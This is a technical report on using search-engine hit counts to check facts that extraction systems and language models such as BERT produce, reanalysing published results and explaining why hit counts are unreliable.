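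odds(true | results) = prior odds × the product, over the five phrases, of P(result | true) / P(result | false)

Suppose the prior odds that a name is a city are even, and that 80% of cities and 10% of other names pass the threshold for each phrase. Each pass multiplies the odds by 8 and each failure by 0.22. A name that passes twice and fails three times has a probability of 0.41, and one that passes all five has a probability of 0.99997. The second figure assumes that the five results are independent given whether the name is a city. If passing one threshold guaranteed passing the rest, five passes would multiply the odds by only 8, giving a probability of 0.89. Etzioni and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of formula pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 and that the estimates are often inaccurate, but they relied on it for ranking.

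Without the hit-count check, 71% of the names extracted as cities were correct. Keeping only names above a probability threshold raised precision to 98% while retaining 76% of the true cities found. For countries, precision rose from 35% to 79%, with 87% of the true countries retained. Simple thresholds on PMI worked better than thresholds on raw counts or a smooth curve fitted to the PMI values of only 20 examples.

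When the category was countries, nearly all the confident errors were groups of countries, such as "NAFTA" and "North America". Wrong rejections were more common than wrong acceptances, because valid but obscure names often fell just short of several thresholds. Both problems would also arise with borders, because nearby countries are plausible wrong answers and some true neighbours are very small.

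### The urns model

A year later, in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, Downey, Etzioni and Soderland studied what can be inferred from repetition alone. For example, they asked how likely a name is to be a country if it appears k times in n sentences that match a pattern such as "countries such as …".

The usual answer was a formula called noisy-or. It treats each mention as a separate assertion that is right with probability p, so the name is wrong only if every mention is wrong:

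P(true) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.9, noisy-or gives a name mentioned once a probability of 0.9 and a name mentioned twice a probability of 0.99. In a sample of about 50,000 extractions, "Japan" appeared 1,723 times and "Norway" 295 times. Names that appeared only once, such as "Chicken Mole" and "Religion Paraguay", still get a probability of 0.9.

Downey and colleagues picture extraction as drawing labelled balls from an urn and putting each one back. Some labels are correct (the set C) and the rest are errors (the set E). A label can be on many balls, and correct labels tend to be on more balls than errors are. If a label is on r of the urn's s balls, the chance of drawing it exactly k times in n draws is proportional to (r/s)ᵏ(1 − r/s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over the correct labels and dividing by the total for all labels gives the probability that a label drawn k times is correct:

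P(x ∈ C | k, n) = Σ over C of (r/s)ᵏ(1 − r/s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / Σ over C and E of (r/s)ᵏ(1 − r/s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The formula is easier to read when all correct labels are equally common and so are all errors. Let a be the chance of drawing a particular correct label, and b the chance of drawing a particular error. The odds are then approximately

(|C| / |E|) × (a/b)ᵏ × e^(−n(a − b))

This is Bayes' rule again. The first factor is the prior odds (the number of correct labels divided by the number of errors), and the product of the other two is the likelihood ratio. Each extra mention multiplies the odds by a/b, while a larger sample shrinks them exponentially for a fixed number of mentions.

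Cafarella, Downey and colleagues (2005), in *KnowItNow*, work through a case with 2,000 correct labels and 2,000 errors, in which each correct label is on nine times as many balls as each error. In 10,000 draws, a correct label should appear 4.5 times on average and an error 0.5 times. For a label drawn three times, the odds are 9³ × e⁻⁴, or 13.4, and the probability is 0.93. In 20,000 draws, the averages are 9 and 1, and three mentions look more like an error. The odds fall to 9³ × e⁻⁸, or 0.24, and the probability to 0.20. Extending the calculation to other values of k gives this table:

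| Mentions | Urns, 10,000 draws | Urns, 20,000 draws | Noisy-or, any sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.9999 |

The same count is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct when the sample is larger, because errors have had more chances to recur. In the same urn, 10,000 draws turn up 99% of the correct labels and 39% of the errors at least once. After 100,000 draws, over 99% of the errors have appeared as well, so a filter that keeps every label with a count above zero removes almost nothing. A single hit is likewise weaker evidence for a candidate in a bigger search index, although a count of zero is stronger evidence against it.

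The difference in frequency between correct labels and errors also matters. If each correct label is 90 times as common as each error, and there are 20,000 different errors so that 90% of draws are still correct, a label mentioned three times in 10,000 draws has a 0.999 probability of being correct. Countries are somewhat like this, since there are few of them and most appear constantly. Many real towns appear only once in a large sample, so a single mention is better evidence for a town than for a country.

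In practice, some labels are much more common than others. Downey and colleagues assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common label has a frequency proportional to i⁻ᶻ for some constant z. When they have no labelled examples, they fix the precision of the pattern at 0.9, the number of possible errors at one million and z for errors at 1. The program then alternates between estimating which labels are correct and re-estimating both the number of correct labels and the value of z for them.

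In tests on cities, films, countries and mayors, the model's log likelihoods were on average 15 times better than those of noisy-or and KnowItAll's PMI method, meaning 15 times closer to an ideal score. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the true outcomes, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. The improvement stayed between 8 and 19 times when the fixed values were changed one at a time. With labelled examples to learn from, the advantage fell to 19% over noisy-or, 10% over logistic regression and less than 1% over a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

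The large gain is in the probabilities. For ranking, Cafarella and colleagues found that sorting names by how often they appeared gave about the same precision and recall as the full urns model. Re-ranking one country's neighbours may therefore need nothing more elaborate than the counts. Pooling candidates from different subjects is harder, because some subjects appear on far more pages than others. For relations such as capitals, they divided each candidate's count by the highest count for the same subject, plus one:

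smoothed frequency = freq(subject, object) / (highest freq for that subject + 1)

Suppose a famous country's capital appears 200 times and a wrong city 20 times, while an obscure country's capital appears 3 times. Raw counts rank the wrong city above the obscure capital. The smoothed frequencies are 0.10 for the wrong city and 0.75 for the obscure capital, which reverses the order.

Downey and colleagues also extended the model to several urns, one for each phrase. Their hit counts show why a second phrase helps:

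| Phrase | Atlanta | Canada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… and other cities" | 980 | 286 | 4,710 |
| "cities such as …" | 5,860 | 7 | 9 |

Judged by the first phrase alone, Texas looks much more like a city than Atlanta does. A likely reason is text such as "Houston, Texas and other cities", which can appear on any number of pages. The second phrase doesn't produce this error, so comparing its count reveals the mistake. More pages matching the first phrase would only have made Texas look even more like a city.

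### Calibrated probabilities from a billion pages

The largest test of these ideas came from Google. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2014), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues ran 12 extraction programs on more than a billion web pages and obtained 1.6 billion different triples. They checked 650 million of these against Freebase, a database of manually verified facts, and about 30% were correct. They aimed to give every triple a calibrated probability, based on which programs had found it and on which pages.

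The simplest method counted each combination of program and page as one vote, then divided the votes for an object by all the votes for that subject and relation. An object with 7 votes against three rivals with 1 each scores 0.7, which is usually too low. An object with a single vote and no rivals scores 1, though only 56% of the triples with that score were true.

A Bayesian method called ACCU did better by estimating how reliable each source is. It starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 false values. A source therefore gives a particular value with probability 0.8 if that value is true, and with probability 0.002 (0.2/100) if another value is true. One source multiplies the odds of its value against a rival by 400, and two independent sources multiply them by 160,000. The method works out which values are probably true, uses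 them to re-estimate each source's accuracy, and repeats. A variant, POPACCU, replaces the even spread of errors with the distribution of values found in the data.

After several refinements, including using Freebase to set the initial accuracies, the calibration was fairly good. Of the triples with a predicted probability above 0.9, 94% were true, compared with 60% of those between 0.4 and 0.6 and 20% of those below 0.1. The underestimate in the lowest range matters because 70% of all triples fell there, including, by these figures, nearly half of the true ones.

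Dong and colleagues examined 20 true triples that the system had given a probability of 0. In 13 cases, the subject had several correct objects and the method had picked only one, because it forces the probabilities for each subject and relation to add up to 1. In the other seven, the object was a more general or more specific version of the chosen value. Although the method uses evidence from web pages, it has the same problem as softmax with questions that have several correct answers, such as which countries border Germany.

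### Shared errors and copied pages

If 100 independent sources, each 80% accurate, agreed on an answer, it would almost certainly be right. In the Google data, however, only 60% of triples with 100 votes were true, and 75% of those with 1,000 votes, mainly because a single extraction program could make the same mistake on many pages. Among triples with the same number of votes, those found by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one.

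In a sample of 25 false triples, only 4% repeated something that a page stated. The rest came from misreadings, such as confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel or a book's editor with its author. Keyword matching by a search engine is a much cruder way to interpret text than any of these programs, and the search engine applies the same test to every page. If "Germany", "borders" and "Italy" often appear together in articles about Alpine travel, each article adds to the count without adding evidence that the two countries share a border. The search engine's estimates of hit counts can also be poor.

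Copying creates the same problem even when every page is read correctly. Suppose each independent page that states a fact doubles the odds that it is true. Ten independent pages would multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten pages of which nine are copies of the other should only double them. In the urns model, copying is like drawing one ball and recording it ten times. A rare error can then reach a count that, under the model, would be likely only for a correct label.

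Earlier researchers working on conflicting databases looked for copying by checking for shared mistakes, since independent sources seldom make many of the same ones, and gave copied values less weight. This method compares sources in pairs, which Dong and colleagues could not do for a billion pages. They also had only the extracted triples, so two pages that the same program misread could look like copies of each other. In their sample of 20 confident errors, one value contradicted Freebase but appeared on many pages, and they could not tell whether a false claim had spread or Freebase was wrong.

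Copied pages can affect both the model's odds and the hit count in the Bayes calculation, because the language model may have learned from the same pages that the search engine counts. Enough copies of a false statement raise both the model's score for that statement and its hit count. Multiplying the model's odds by the count's likelihood ratio then uses the same evidence twice.

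## The direct test: Bing hit counts applied to BERT's answers

Singhania and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2023, and Singhania's thesis describes the same experiment at greater length. They looked up BERT's answers for seven kinds of fact on Bing and used the hit counts to filter or re-rank the answers. Filtering raised average precision from 62% to 77%, but recall fell from 52% to 33%. Re-ranking found slightly more of the true answers but also added many more false ones. Both methods lowered the average F1.

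### The facts and the candidate lists

All seven relations allow several correct objects. They cover the elements in a chemical compound, a country's neighbours, a country's official languages, a musician's instruments, the languages a person speaks, a person's occupations, and the neighbours of a state or province. For each relation, Singhania and colleagues took about 200 well-known subjects from Wikidata, along with the objects it lists for them. Compounds had two to six elements, and musicians had one to 27 instruments. The team kept about 50 subjects per relation for the final test and used the rest for tuning and development.

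The model was BERT-large, which has 334 million parameters. To compare prompts without first choosing a cutoff, the researchers used max-F1, the F1 score a list gets when it is cut at the best possible place, chosen using the right answers. For the twelve candidates for Germany in the first table of this report, the best cutoff is just after Denmark. Five of the six countries above the cutoff are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

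Their hand-written prompts had an average max-F1 of 61.3%. The best automatic method, which replaces the words of a prompt with learned vectors, reached 59.4%. So even with ideal cutoffs, the lists were far from complete and correct. BERT never generated 27.75% of the valid objects and ranked another 26.90% below the ideal cutoff. A web search could help only with the objects ranked below the cutoff.

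State borders were the hardest relation, with a max-F1 of 25.7%. The ideal cutoff for these lists came at position 285 on average, compared with position 9 for country borders. Lists with no correct candidate probably explain the high average. Singhania and colleagues appear to record the cutoff for such lists as 499, because the average cutoff was 499 for one prompt that never produced a correct state. If so, about 57% of the states had no correct neighbour anywhere on BERT's list.

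### Choosing answers without the web

Before using Bing, the researchers tried five rules for choosing answers with BERT alone. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the twelve candidates for Germany, with the settings in Singhania's thesis, and gives average test scores for all seven relations.

| Rule | Countries accepted for Germany | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
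| Keep the top k (here 5) | Austria, France, Italy, Poland, Switzerland | 54.1% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Keep probabilities of at least x (here 0.08) | Austria, France, Italy, Poland | 57.9% | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| Keep the top candidates while their total probability is at most x (here 0.6) | Austria, France, Italy, Poland, Switzerland | 43.8% | 51.1% | 34.4% |
| Ask BERT how many objects there are | The top seven, including Italy and Russia | 27.7% | 59.5% | 35.1% |
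| Ask BERT whether each candidate is right | None | 9.1% | 45.3% | 8.0% |

The thesis also includes Denmark in the third example, but Denmark would take the total to 0.607, over the limit. The abstract of the 2023 paper attributes the best F1, 49.5%, to the probability cutoff, but in the results that score came from keeping the top k.

Prompting BERT for the number of answers worked badly. For the number of countries Germany borders, its most probable words were "several" and "many", and its most probable number was "seven". In the main test, it almost always gave a number above ten, which was too many for most subjects. Prompting BERT to check its own answers worked even worse. It usually gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", whether the candidate was true or false, so the rule accepted nearly every candidate. Its precision for country borders was 1.9%.

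The probability cutoff became the baseline for the Bing test. Singhania and colleagues learned a separate cutoff for each relation, from about 0.01 for occupations to 0.15 for official languages. Even within one relation, a single cutoff can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In an example from *LM-KBC*, Singhania, Nguyen and Razniewski's (2022) overview of a competition to build databases of facts from language models, BERT assigns India a probability of 10.1% as a neighbour of Vietnam and Belgium 2.2% as a neighbour of Germany. Any cutoff low enough to keep Belgium, which is correct, also keeps India, which is wrong.

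The competition's winning BERT system instead used a relative rule, accepting a candidate if its probability was at least 80% of the previous candidate's. For Germany's twelve candidates, the rule accepts Austria and France, which are both correct, then stops at Italy, whose probability is 73% of France's. It misses Germany's other seven neighbours.

### Two ways to use the counts

For each candidate, the researchers sent Bing the whole triple as a natural-language query, such as "Germany borders Austria". Filtering kept the candidates with a hit count above zero. Re-ranking, as Singhania describes it in the thesis, divides each remaining candidate's hit count h by its rank r in BERT's list:

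score(o) = h(o) / r(o)

Dividing each score by the total for the list then gives new probabilities that add up to 1.

The example below uses the top five candidates from a BERT-large list for Germany in the 2023 paper. That list differs from the twelve-country list. The hit counts are invented.

| Candidate | Borders Germany? | BERT's rank | BERT's probability | Invented hit count | Count ÷ rank | New probability |
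|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | yes | 1 | 0.14 | 900 | 900 | 0.23 |
| Austria | yes | 2 | 0.12 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| France | yes | 3 | 0.09 | 2,400 | 800 | 0.21 |
| Italy | no | 4 | 0.06 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0.31 |
| Belgium | yes | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Italy moves from fourth place to first because its large count outweighs its lower rank. Belgium, a true neighbour, drops out because its query matched no pages. Adding the counts makes a correct selection worse in this example, since a probability cutoff of 0.07, the average the researchers learned for this relation, would have accepted Poland, France and Austria from the original list and rejected Italy.

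The formula uses BERT's ranks and ignores the size of the gaps between its probabilities. For Singapore, BERT gives Malaysia a probability of 0.7 and Thailand 0.1, but Thailand still overtakes Malaysia if it has more than twice as many hits. Ignoring the gaps can also help. For the language spoken by Alessandra Ambrosio, a Brazilian fashion model, BERT gives Italian a probability of 0.9 and ranks Portuguese sixth with 0.01. Portuguese needs more than six times as many hits as Italian to take first place. If the formula multiplied hit counts by probabilities, Portuguese would need more than 90 times as many.

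Unlike Turney's PMI score, the formula doesn't divide by the candidate's own hit count, so it favours common names. It also isn't fitted to labelled answers. The new probabilities are shares of a total, so a share of 0.31 for Italy doesn't mean that 31% of candidates with similar shares are correct.

The 2023 paper describes re-ranking differently. There, candidates with non-zero hit counts are "calibrated to the highest probability". This seems to mean that any candidate with hits, however many, gets the top probability on the list, while the others keep their own. In the example, Italy would rise to 0.14 along with Austria and France, and Belgium would stay at 0.05.

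### Results by relation

Each cell in this table gives the scores for the probability cutoff, filtering and re-ranking, in that order, as percentages. The last row gives the averages over the seven relations.

| Relation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in a compound | 60.3 / 84.2 / 57.0 | 76.4 / 17.7 / 80.9 | 65.4 / 17.0 / 64.1 |
| Neighbours of a country | 74.7 / 82.3 / 58.9 | 55.4 / 53.5 / 69.4 | 58.5 / 56.0 / 58.8 |
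| Official languages | 94.3 / 91.7 / 69.3 | 80.0 / 68.3 / 81.6 | 83.4 / 71.1 / 69.3 |
| Instruments | 51.3 / 83.0 / 27.7 | 46.5 / 30.1 / 53.2 | 41.5 / 33.8 / 32.4 |
| Languages spoken | 69.6 / 83.0 / 48.5 | 56.7 / 19.7 / 66.3 | 60.0 / 22.1 / 51.2 |
| Occupations | 23.0 / 19.7 / 19.8 | 31.3 / 23.7 / 24.1 | 25.4 / 20.3 / 20.5 |
| Neighbours of a state | 63.1 / 93.0 / 69.0 | 21.1 / 18.3 / 21.9 | 24.9 / 22.3 / 23.4 |
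| Average | 62.3 / 76.7 / 50.1 | 52.5 / 33.1 / 56.8 | 51.3 / 34.7 / 45.7 |

The baseline average here differs from the published Bing results, where Singhania and colleagues print baseline averages of 57.9, 59.2 and 47.4 and describe re-ranking's F1 of 45.7 as similar. Those baseline averages come from the earlier comparison of five rules, which used different prompts for four of the relations. The baseline's seven F1 scores here add up to 359.1, so their average is 51.3. Both accounts give this correct average elsewhere, in a table for the same prompts.

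Re-ranking therefore lowers F1 by 5.6 points, not the 1.7 points implied by the printed average. The correction also resolves a contradiction with the text, where Singhania and colleagues write that re-ranking increased recall. That is true against the correct baseline of 52.5% but false against the printed 59.2%.

Most of the difference between the two baselines comes from occupations. With the earlier prompt, the learned cutoff was zero, so BERT's entire candidate list was accepted and F1 was 6.1%. A different prompt raised F1 to 25.4%. The researchers present the second set of prompts as a better choice for the probability cutoff, so the comparison may be a little unfair to Bing. Prompts chosen to suit re-ranking might have narrowed the gap.

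Re-ranking improved F1 for only one relation, country borders, by 0.3 points. It raised recall for that relation by 14 points and lowered precision by almost 16. Filtering reduced F1 for all seven relations.

These results suggest that the researchers did not run the thesis version of re-ranking. That version drops candidates with no hits, just as filtering does, so it could never find more true objects than filtering. But re-ranking's recall for compounds was 80.9%, compared with 17.7% for filtering.

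Even if filtering also removed candidates below the probability cutoff and re-ranking brought some of them back, that wouldn't account for the difference. The baseline accepted 76.4% of the true elements, so at most 23.6% were below its cutoff. Adding all of these to filtering's 17.7% gives only 41.3%.

The 2023 description fits better. In it, re-ranking accepts everything the baseline accepts, plus every candidate with a hit. Its recall should therefore be at least as high as that of either other method, and it is for every relation except occupations. If this reading is right, the experiment tested only whether Bing found any pages, not whether larger counts are better evidence than smaller ones.

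### Empty lists and the gain in precision

The scoring may account for part of filtering's 14-point gain in precision. A filter can leave a subject with no answers. Precision is then zero correct answers out of zero, so the scorer has to choose a value. Singhania and colleagues don't give their rule, but Singhania, Nguyen and Razniewski give one for the competition, which used a related dataset. There, an empty list had a precision of 1, so a system that returned nothing for any subject got 100% precision. If the subject had any correct objects, the empty list's recall and F1 were 0.

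The same rule would explain the odd scores for compounds, where filtering's average F1 (17.0%) is lower than both its precision (84.2%) and its recall (17.7%). F1 always lies between precision and recall for a single list, but this need not hold for averages when some lists are empty. If filtering returned a perfect list for one compound and nothing for four others, the averages would be 100% precision, 20% recall and 20% F1.

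The published figures are hard to explain without such a rule. No compound in the data has more than six elements, so any list with at least one correct element has a recall of at least 1/6 and an F1 of at least 2/7 of its precision. If only such lists contributed to the average precision of 84.2%, the average F1 would be at least 24.1%, but it was 17.0%. Either the researchers counted empty lists as precise, or they left them out of the precision average.

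If empty lists had a precision of 1, similar reasoning shows that at least a quarter of the compound lists must have been empty. At most about two-thirds were, because F1 can't exceed the midpoint of precision and recall. Precision for the non-empty lists was then between 51% and 79%. The baseline's precision was 60.3%, so filtering may not have made the accepted elements more reliable.

The scores for country borders fit the same explanation. Filtering raised average precision by 7.6 points and lowered average recall by only 1.9, yet the average of the countries' own F1 scores fell from 58.5% to 56.0%, as it would if some lists became empty. F1 calculated directly from average precision and recall would have risen from 63.6% to 64.8%.

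This matters to anyone using hit counts to build a database. An empty list adds no facts, true or false, so it doesn't affect the database's precision, which depends only on the facts it contains.

### Why the results varied so much

Filtering depends on people having written the fact in words that the query can match. "Germany borders Austria" is a natural sentence, and filtering for country borders lost hardly any true neighbours. People have less reason to write that a compound contains carbon, because readers can see that from its formula. At least three-quarters of the true elements that the baseline accepted had no hits. Filtering also reduced recall for spoken languages from 56.7% to 19.7%. Biographies often don't mention that someone speaks the language of their own country.

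Filtering makes sense only if true candidates almost never have zero hits, and for compounds and spoken languages that condition clearly failed.

For instruments, filtering raised precision from 51.3% to 83.0% but lowered recall from 46.5% to 30.1%. Re-ranking instead lowered precision, to 27.7%. Singhania doesn't explain the drop, but pages about bands are a likely cause. For Andy Hurley, the drummer in Fall Out Boy, BERT ranks guitar first, then piano and bass, with drums seventh. A page about the band could easily mention Hurley, guitar and bass together, so if Bing matched the words without requiring the exact phrase, the wrong instruments would get hits too.

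Gaps in Wikidata may explain some of the apparent errors. Wikidata listed only three instruments for Bruce Springsteen, who has recorded with more. The test would have counted any other instrument as wrong, even if web pages correctly supported it.

For official languages, the baseline's precision was already 94.3%, so re-ranking had little room to improve it. It raised recall by 1.6 points but cut precision by 25 points. Many false candidates are languages that people use in the country. With one prompt for Algeria, BERT gives French a probability of 0.47 and Arabic 0.40. French is widely used there but isn't an official language, and a page that explains this contains much the same words as a page that wrongly calls French official.

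Re-ranking often cannot recover the correct languages that BERT misses. South Africa had eleven official languages in the data, but English was the only one among BERT's top seven candidates. Dutch, French and Portuguese came next. Search hits could move these three further up, while Zulu and Xhosa could benefit only if they appeared lower down the list.

Occupations had a different problem. BERT's top candidates for Donald Trump included "name", "personality" and "person", which the check meant to remove words of the wrong type had missed. Trump is a person, so finding pages that support that statement doesn't show that "person" isn't an occupation. Both methods using Bing had lower precision and recall than the baseline for occupations.

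### How far the test goes

Singhania and colleagues don't report ECE or the Brier score, so it is unknown whether the new probabilities matched the share of correct answers better than BERT's did. They also don't report AUROC, which would have helped to distinguish a poor ranking from a poor cutoff. The new scores could have ranked the answers usefully and still produced a poor F1 because the cutoff was wrong for them.

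The test sets were also small. With 50 countries, a 15-point rise in F1 for one country would produce the whole 0.3-point gain for borders. If F1 scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across countries, their average has a standard error of about 4 points. The 14-point loss for official languages is harder to explain by chance, but the researchers give no error bars or significance tests for any of the differences.

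The researchers applied Bing to only one model but tested others without it. BERT-base and two versions of RoBERTa, a similar model, had max-F1 scores between 54.8% and 60.6%. When the researchers kept each model's top k answers, T5-large and BART-large, which generate text, had ordinary F1 scores of 40.3% and 30.8%, compared with 49.5% for BERT-large. These results don't show how Bing would affect a newer model with better answers.

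Every candidate in the published sample lists is a single word, although the thesis has a method for scoring longer names. For the Dutch province of Gelderland, BERT outputs "holland", but the provinces are called North Holland and South Holland, so searching for "holland" can't make it the right object.

Bing's counts also have problems. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) describes search engines that round their hit counts or estimate them from part of the index, so even a count of zero may not be reliable.

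The comparison also leaves out corrections that need no web data, such as dividing each answer's probability by its probability under a neutral prompt. The researchers didn't train a model to combine BERT's probability with the hit count, either. The result is therefore evidence against two simple rules for using hit counts, but it doesn't show whether the same counts could be useful in a better method.

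Stronger systems soon did well without search counts. In the 2022 competition, the winning BERT system had an F1 of 55.0% after further training on facts from Wikidata. A system built on GPT-3 reached 67.6%. It gave the model four worked examples for each relation, then asked whether each answer was true or false, and its developers found that this check helped a lot. The same idea had failed with BERT, which was given no examples. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Bing results, because the competition had 12 relations and included subjects with no correct objects.

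*LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's fourth round. According to Singhania's thesis, systems in the 2023 and 2024 rounds reached F1 scores of up to almost 90%, especially on easy relations with well-known subjects. Questions with no correct answer and questions with numerical answers remained difficult.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Singhania gave three of these questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking each for a "concise and complete" list. The models could search the web and reason before answering, so their answers don't show what they had memorised. Singhania chose the questions as illustrations, and three are too few to estimate overall accuracy.

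The first question was which governorates, or provinces, border Giza in Egypt. Wikidata lists eleven. GPT-5 listed ten of them, omitting the Red Sea Governorate. Gemini's answer gave the total as seven but listed eight. Neither model listed a false neighbour.

The second was about Brian Jones of the Rolling Stones, for whom Wikidata lists 27 instruments. GPT-5 named about half of these, and Gemini about three-quarters. Both left out the banjo and the mandolin. GPT-5 offered to list over 20 if asked, so its first answer didn't include everything it could have found. Both also named the autoharp, which isn't on the Wikidata list, so an exact comparison would count it as an error even if Jones did play it.

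For the official languages of Afghanistan, both models answered Pashto and Dari, while Wikidata lists eight languages, so their recall is only 25% on a strict count. But GPT-5 also named the other six as languages that could have official status in regions where most people speak them, citing the country's 2004 constitution. Gemini named five of the six. The low score is therefore due more to what counts as an official language than to missing knowledge.

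BERT's candidate lists contained many false answers, so a filter had plenty to remove. These newer answers contained few or none, and their main fault was leaving out correct answers. Checking each proposed neighbour of Giza against a search engine would risk rejecting a correct one, and it would not add the missing Red Sea Governorate to GPT-5's list.

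## What a hit count measures

A hit count is an estimate of the number of web pages that match a query, and sometimes a very bad one, but filtering and re-ranking both use it as if it were the actual number. Even an exact count would only measure how many pages contain certain words.

### How search engines estimate matches

A search engine's index lists, for every word, the pages that contain it. *Estimating search engine index size variability* (Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016) explains why engines rarely count every match. For the query "Germany borders Austria", the engine goes through the lists for the three words in parallel, starting with the pages it ranks highest. It stops when it has found enough matches, perhaps 1,000, and estimates the total from the part of the lists it has covered. The index is also spread over many servers, some of which may be overloaded or out of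 date.

Suppose a search engine checks the first 100,000 of 5 million pages, finds 1,000 matches, and scales up to an estimate of 50,000. If matches are half as common among the remaining pages, the true number is only 25,500. Search companies keep their real formulas secret, so this example only illustrates how stopping early can distort a count.

Stopping early also explains why a narrower query can have a higher count. Language Log's *Climategate, Tiger, and Google hit counts* reported in 2009 that adding words to a Google query often raised the number of hits, even though fewer pages should have matched. Matt Cutts of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google's Results Number Doesn't Make Sense To Searchers*, said that excluding a word makes the engine look further down its lists, which can produce a larger and more accurate estimate. Cutts gave the same reason for estimates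 that change between the first and second pages of results.

The estimate can be far larger than the number of results a user can see. Davis (2015), in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, searched Google for the exact phrase "it is you who are mad". Google reported about 2,840,000 results but returned 40. Eighteen days later, it reported about 119,000 and returned 28. Bing had similar gaps. In *Why is Bing search API not returning correct number of results?*, a developer, jamesh, described a query to Bing's API (an interface that lets programs send queries) with 4,360,000 estimated matches that produced 130 results over six requests. Davis notes that the estimate might be closer to the true count than the short list of results is, but that wouldn't explain why Google's estimate fell by a factor of 24 in 18 days.

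### Useful on average, unreliable in close comparisons

*Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams* (Keller and Lapata, 2003) provides the best early evidence for hit counts. Keller and Lapata looked up 540 word pairs, such as "hungry animal" and "fulfil obligation". Half of the pairs occurred in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. For that half, Google's counts correlated with the corpus counts at 0.72 to 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, depending on the type of pair. The corpus counts correlated about as well with counts from a collection of American news, at 0.67 to 0.81.

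People also rated how plausible each pair was. Google's counts correlated with these ratings at 0.62 to 0.69, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for counts from the British corpus. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.60 to 0.64, so the web counts predicted the ratings about as well as one person's ratings did.

These correlations can be high even if individual counts are far off, because the pairs varied so much in frequency. Google's counts for the pairs in the British corpus ranged from about 4 hits to 2 million, with a standard deviation of roughly a factor of ten. Random errors that typically doubled or halved a count would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96. Counts with errors of that size can separate common phrases from rare ones, but they can't reliably rank two candidates with similar counts.

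Large errors in hit counts were common. In *Googleology is Bad Science*, a 2007 article against using search engines for this kind of research, Kilgarriff repeated 30 queries a day later. Nine counts differed by more than 10%, and six differed by a factor of two. Google's API also gave much lower counts than its website, many of them only one-eighteenth as large.

Thelwall and Sud, in *Webometric Research with the Bing Search API 2.0*, tested whether Bing's counts were consistent in 2011. For example, the number of pages containing "saxophone" should equal the number with "saxophone" and "people" plus the number with "saxophone" but not "people". They checked 59,545 words this way and found that differences of up to about 50% were common. They concluded that counts above 100 were unreliable. In the invented Bing example for Germany, Italy's re-ranking score was only 20% higher than Austria's,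 so an ordinary error could have reversed their order.

Thelwall and Sud also describe a bias against rarely mentioned candidates. Bing's counts below about 300 seemed to exclude duplicates and extra pages from the same website, which cut the number roughly in half. Counts above 8,000 seemed to include those pages. If so, the ratio of a famous candidate's count to an obscure one's would look about twice as large as it was.

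The swings were much larger over longer periods. Van den Bosch and colleagues sent the same 28 words to Google and Bing every day from March 2006 to January 2015, then used the hit counts to estimate the size of each index. Their estimate for Google peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011. It was below 2 billion on November 24, 2014, and back at 45.7 billion six weeks later. Of 24 changes Google announced to its systems, 20 coincided with a sudden jump or step in the estimates.

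Counts for different words mostly rose and fell together. That helps re-ranking, since multiplying every count by the same number leaves the order unchanged. But between mid-2011 and the end of 2013, the size estimate based on "the" was about 20% below the average, while the one based on "basketball" was 10 to 20 billion pages above it. Sending all the queries for one subject on the same day would therefore remove only part of the error.

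Small counts seem to be steadier than large ones. *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries in search engines* (Font-Julian, Ontalba Ruipérez and Orduña Malea, 2018) compared the totals on the first and last pages of results for 100 websites. Bing's two totals were almost identical when the first was below about 1,000. For the Library of Congress's very large site, the total fell from 2,300,000 on the first page to 626 on the fiftieth. Filtering depends only on whether a count is zero, so these errors should affect it less than they affect a re-ranking formula that uses the size of every count.

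Hit counts are also more reliable for single words than for the longer queries that triples usually need. A query for a triple has at least three words unless it leaves out the relation. In *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results*, Thelwall found broadly consistent counts for 1,587 single words across three engines, although Google and Yahoo reported five to six times as many hits as Microsoft's engine. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Uyar in which counts were accurate nearly twice as often for single words as for longer queries.

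It is unclear whether the problems have eased. In 2005, researchers found that Google gave fewer results for "Chirac OR Sarkozy" than for "Chirac" alone, which is logically impossible. Davis could not reproduce such contradictions in a few tests in 2015. But Tanomura's survey of about nine years, *Reliability of Hit Counts Returned by Search Engines Revisited* (2017), found no sign that logical inconsistencies were declining, and counts seemed to be becoming less stable again in late 2016. According to Microsoft's Bing documentation, *Paging search results*, the estimated number of matches is likely to change from one request to the next.

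### Three queries for the same triple

A user can look up (Germany, borders, Austria) in at least three ways: by searching for the exact phrase "Germany borders Austria" in quotation marks, for the two countries' names anywhere on a page, or for the whole statement without quotation marks. In 2011, Bing required all unquoted words to appear on the page, in any order.

The table applies these rules to five invented pages, each containing a single sentence.

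| Text on the page | States that they share a border? | Exact phrase | Both names | Unquoted statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany borders Austria to the south. | yes | match | match | match |
| Germany borders Denmark, Poland, Austria and six other countries. | yes | – | match | match |
| Austria shares a frontier with Germany. | yes | – | match | – |
| Austria beat Germany at football. | no | – | match | – |
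| Austria closed its borders to travellers from Germany. | no | – | match | match |

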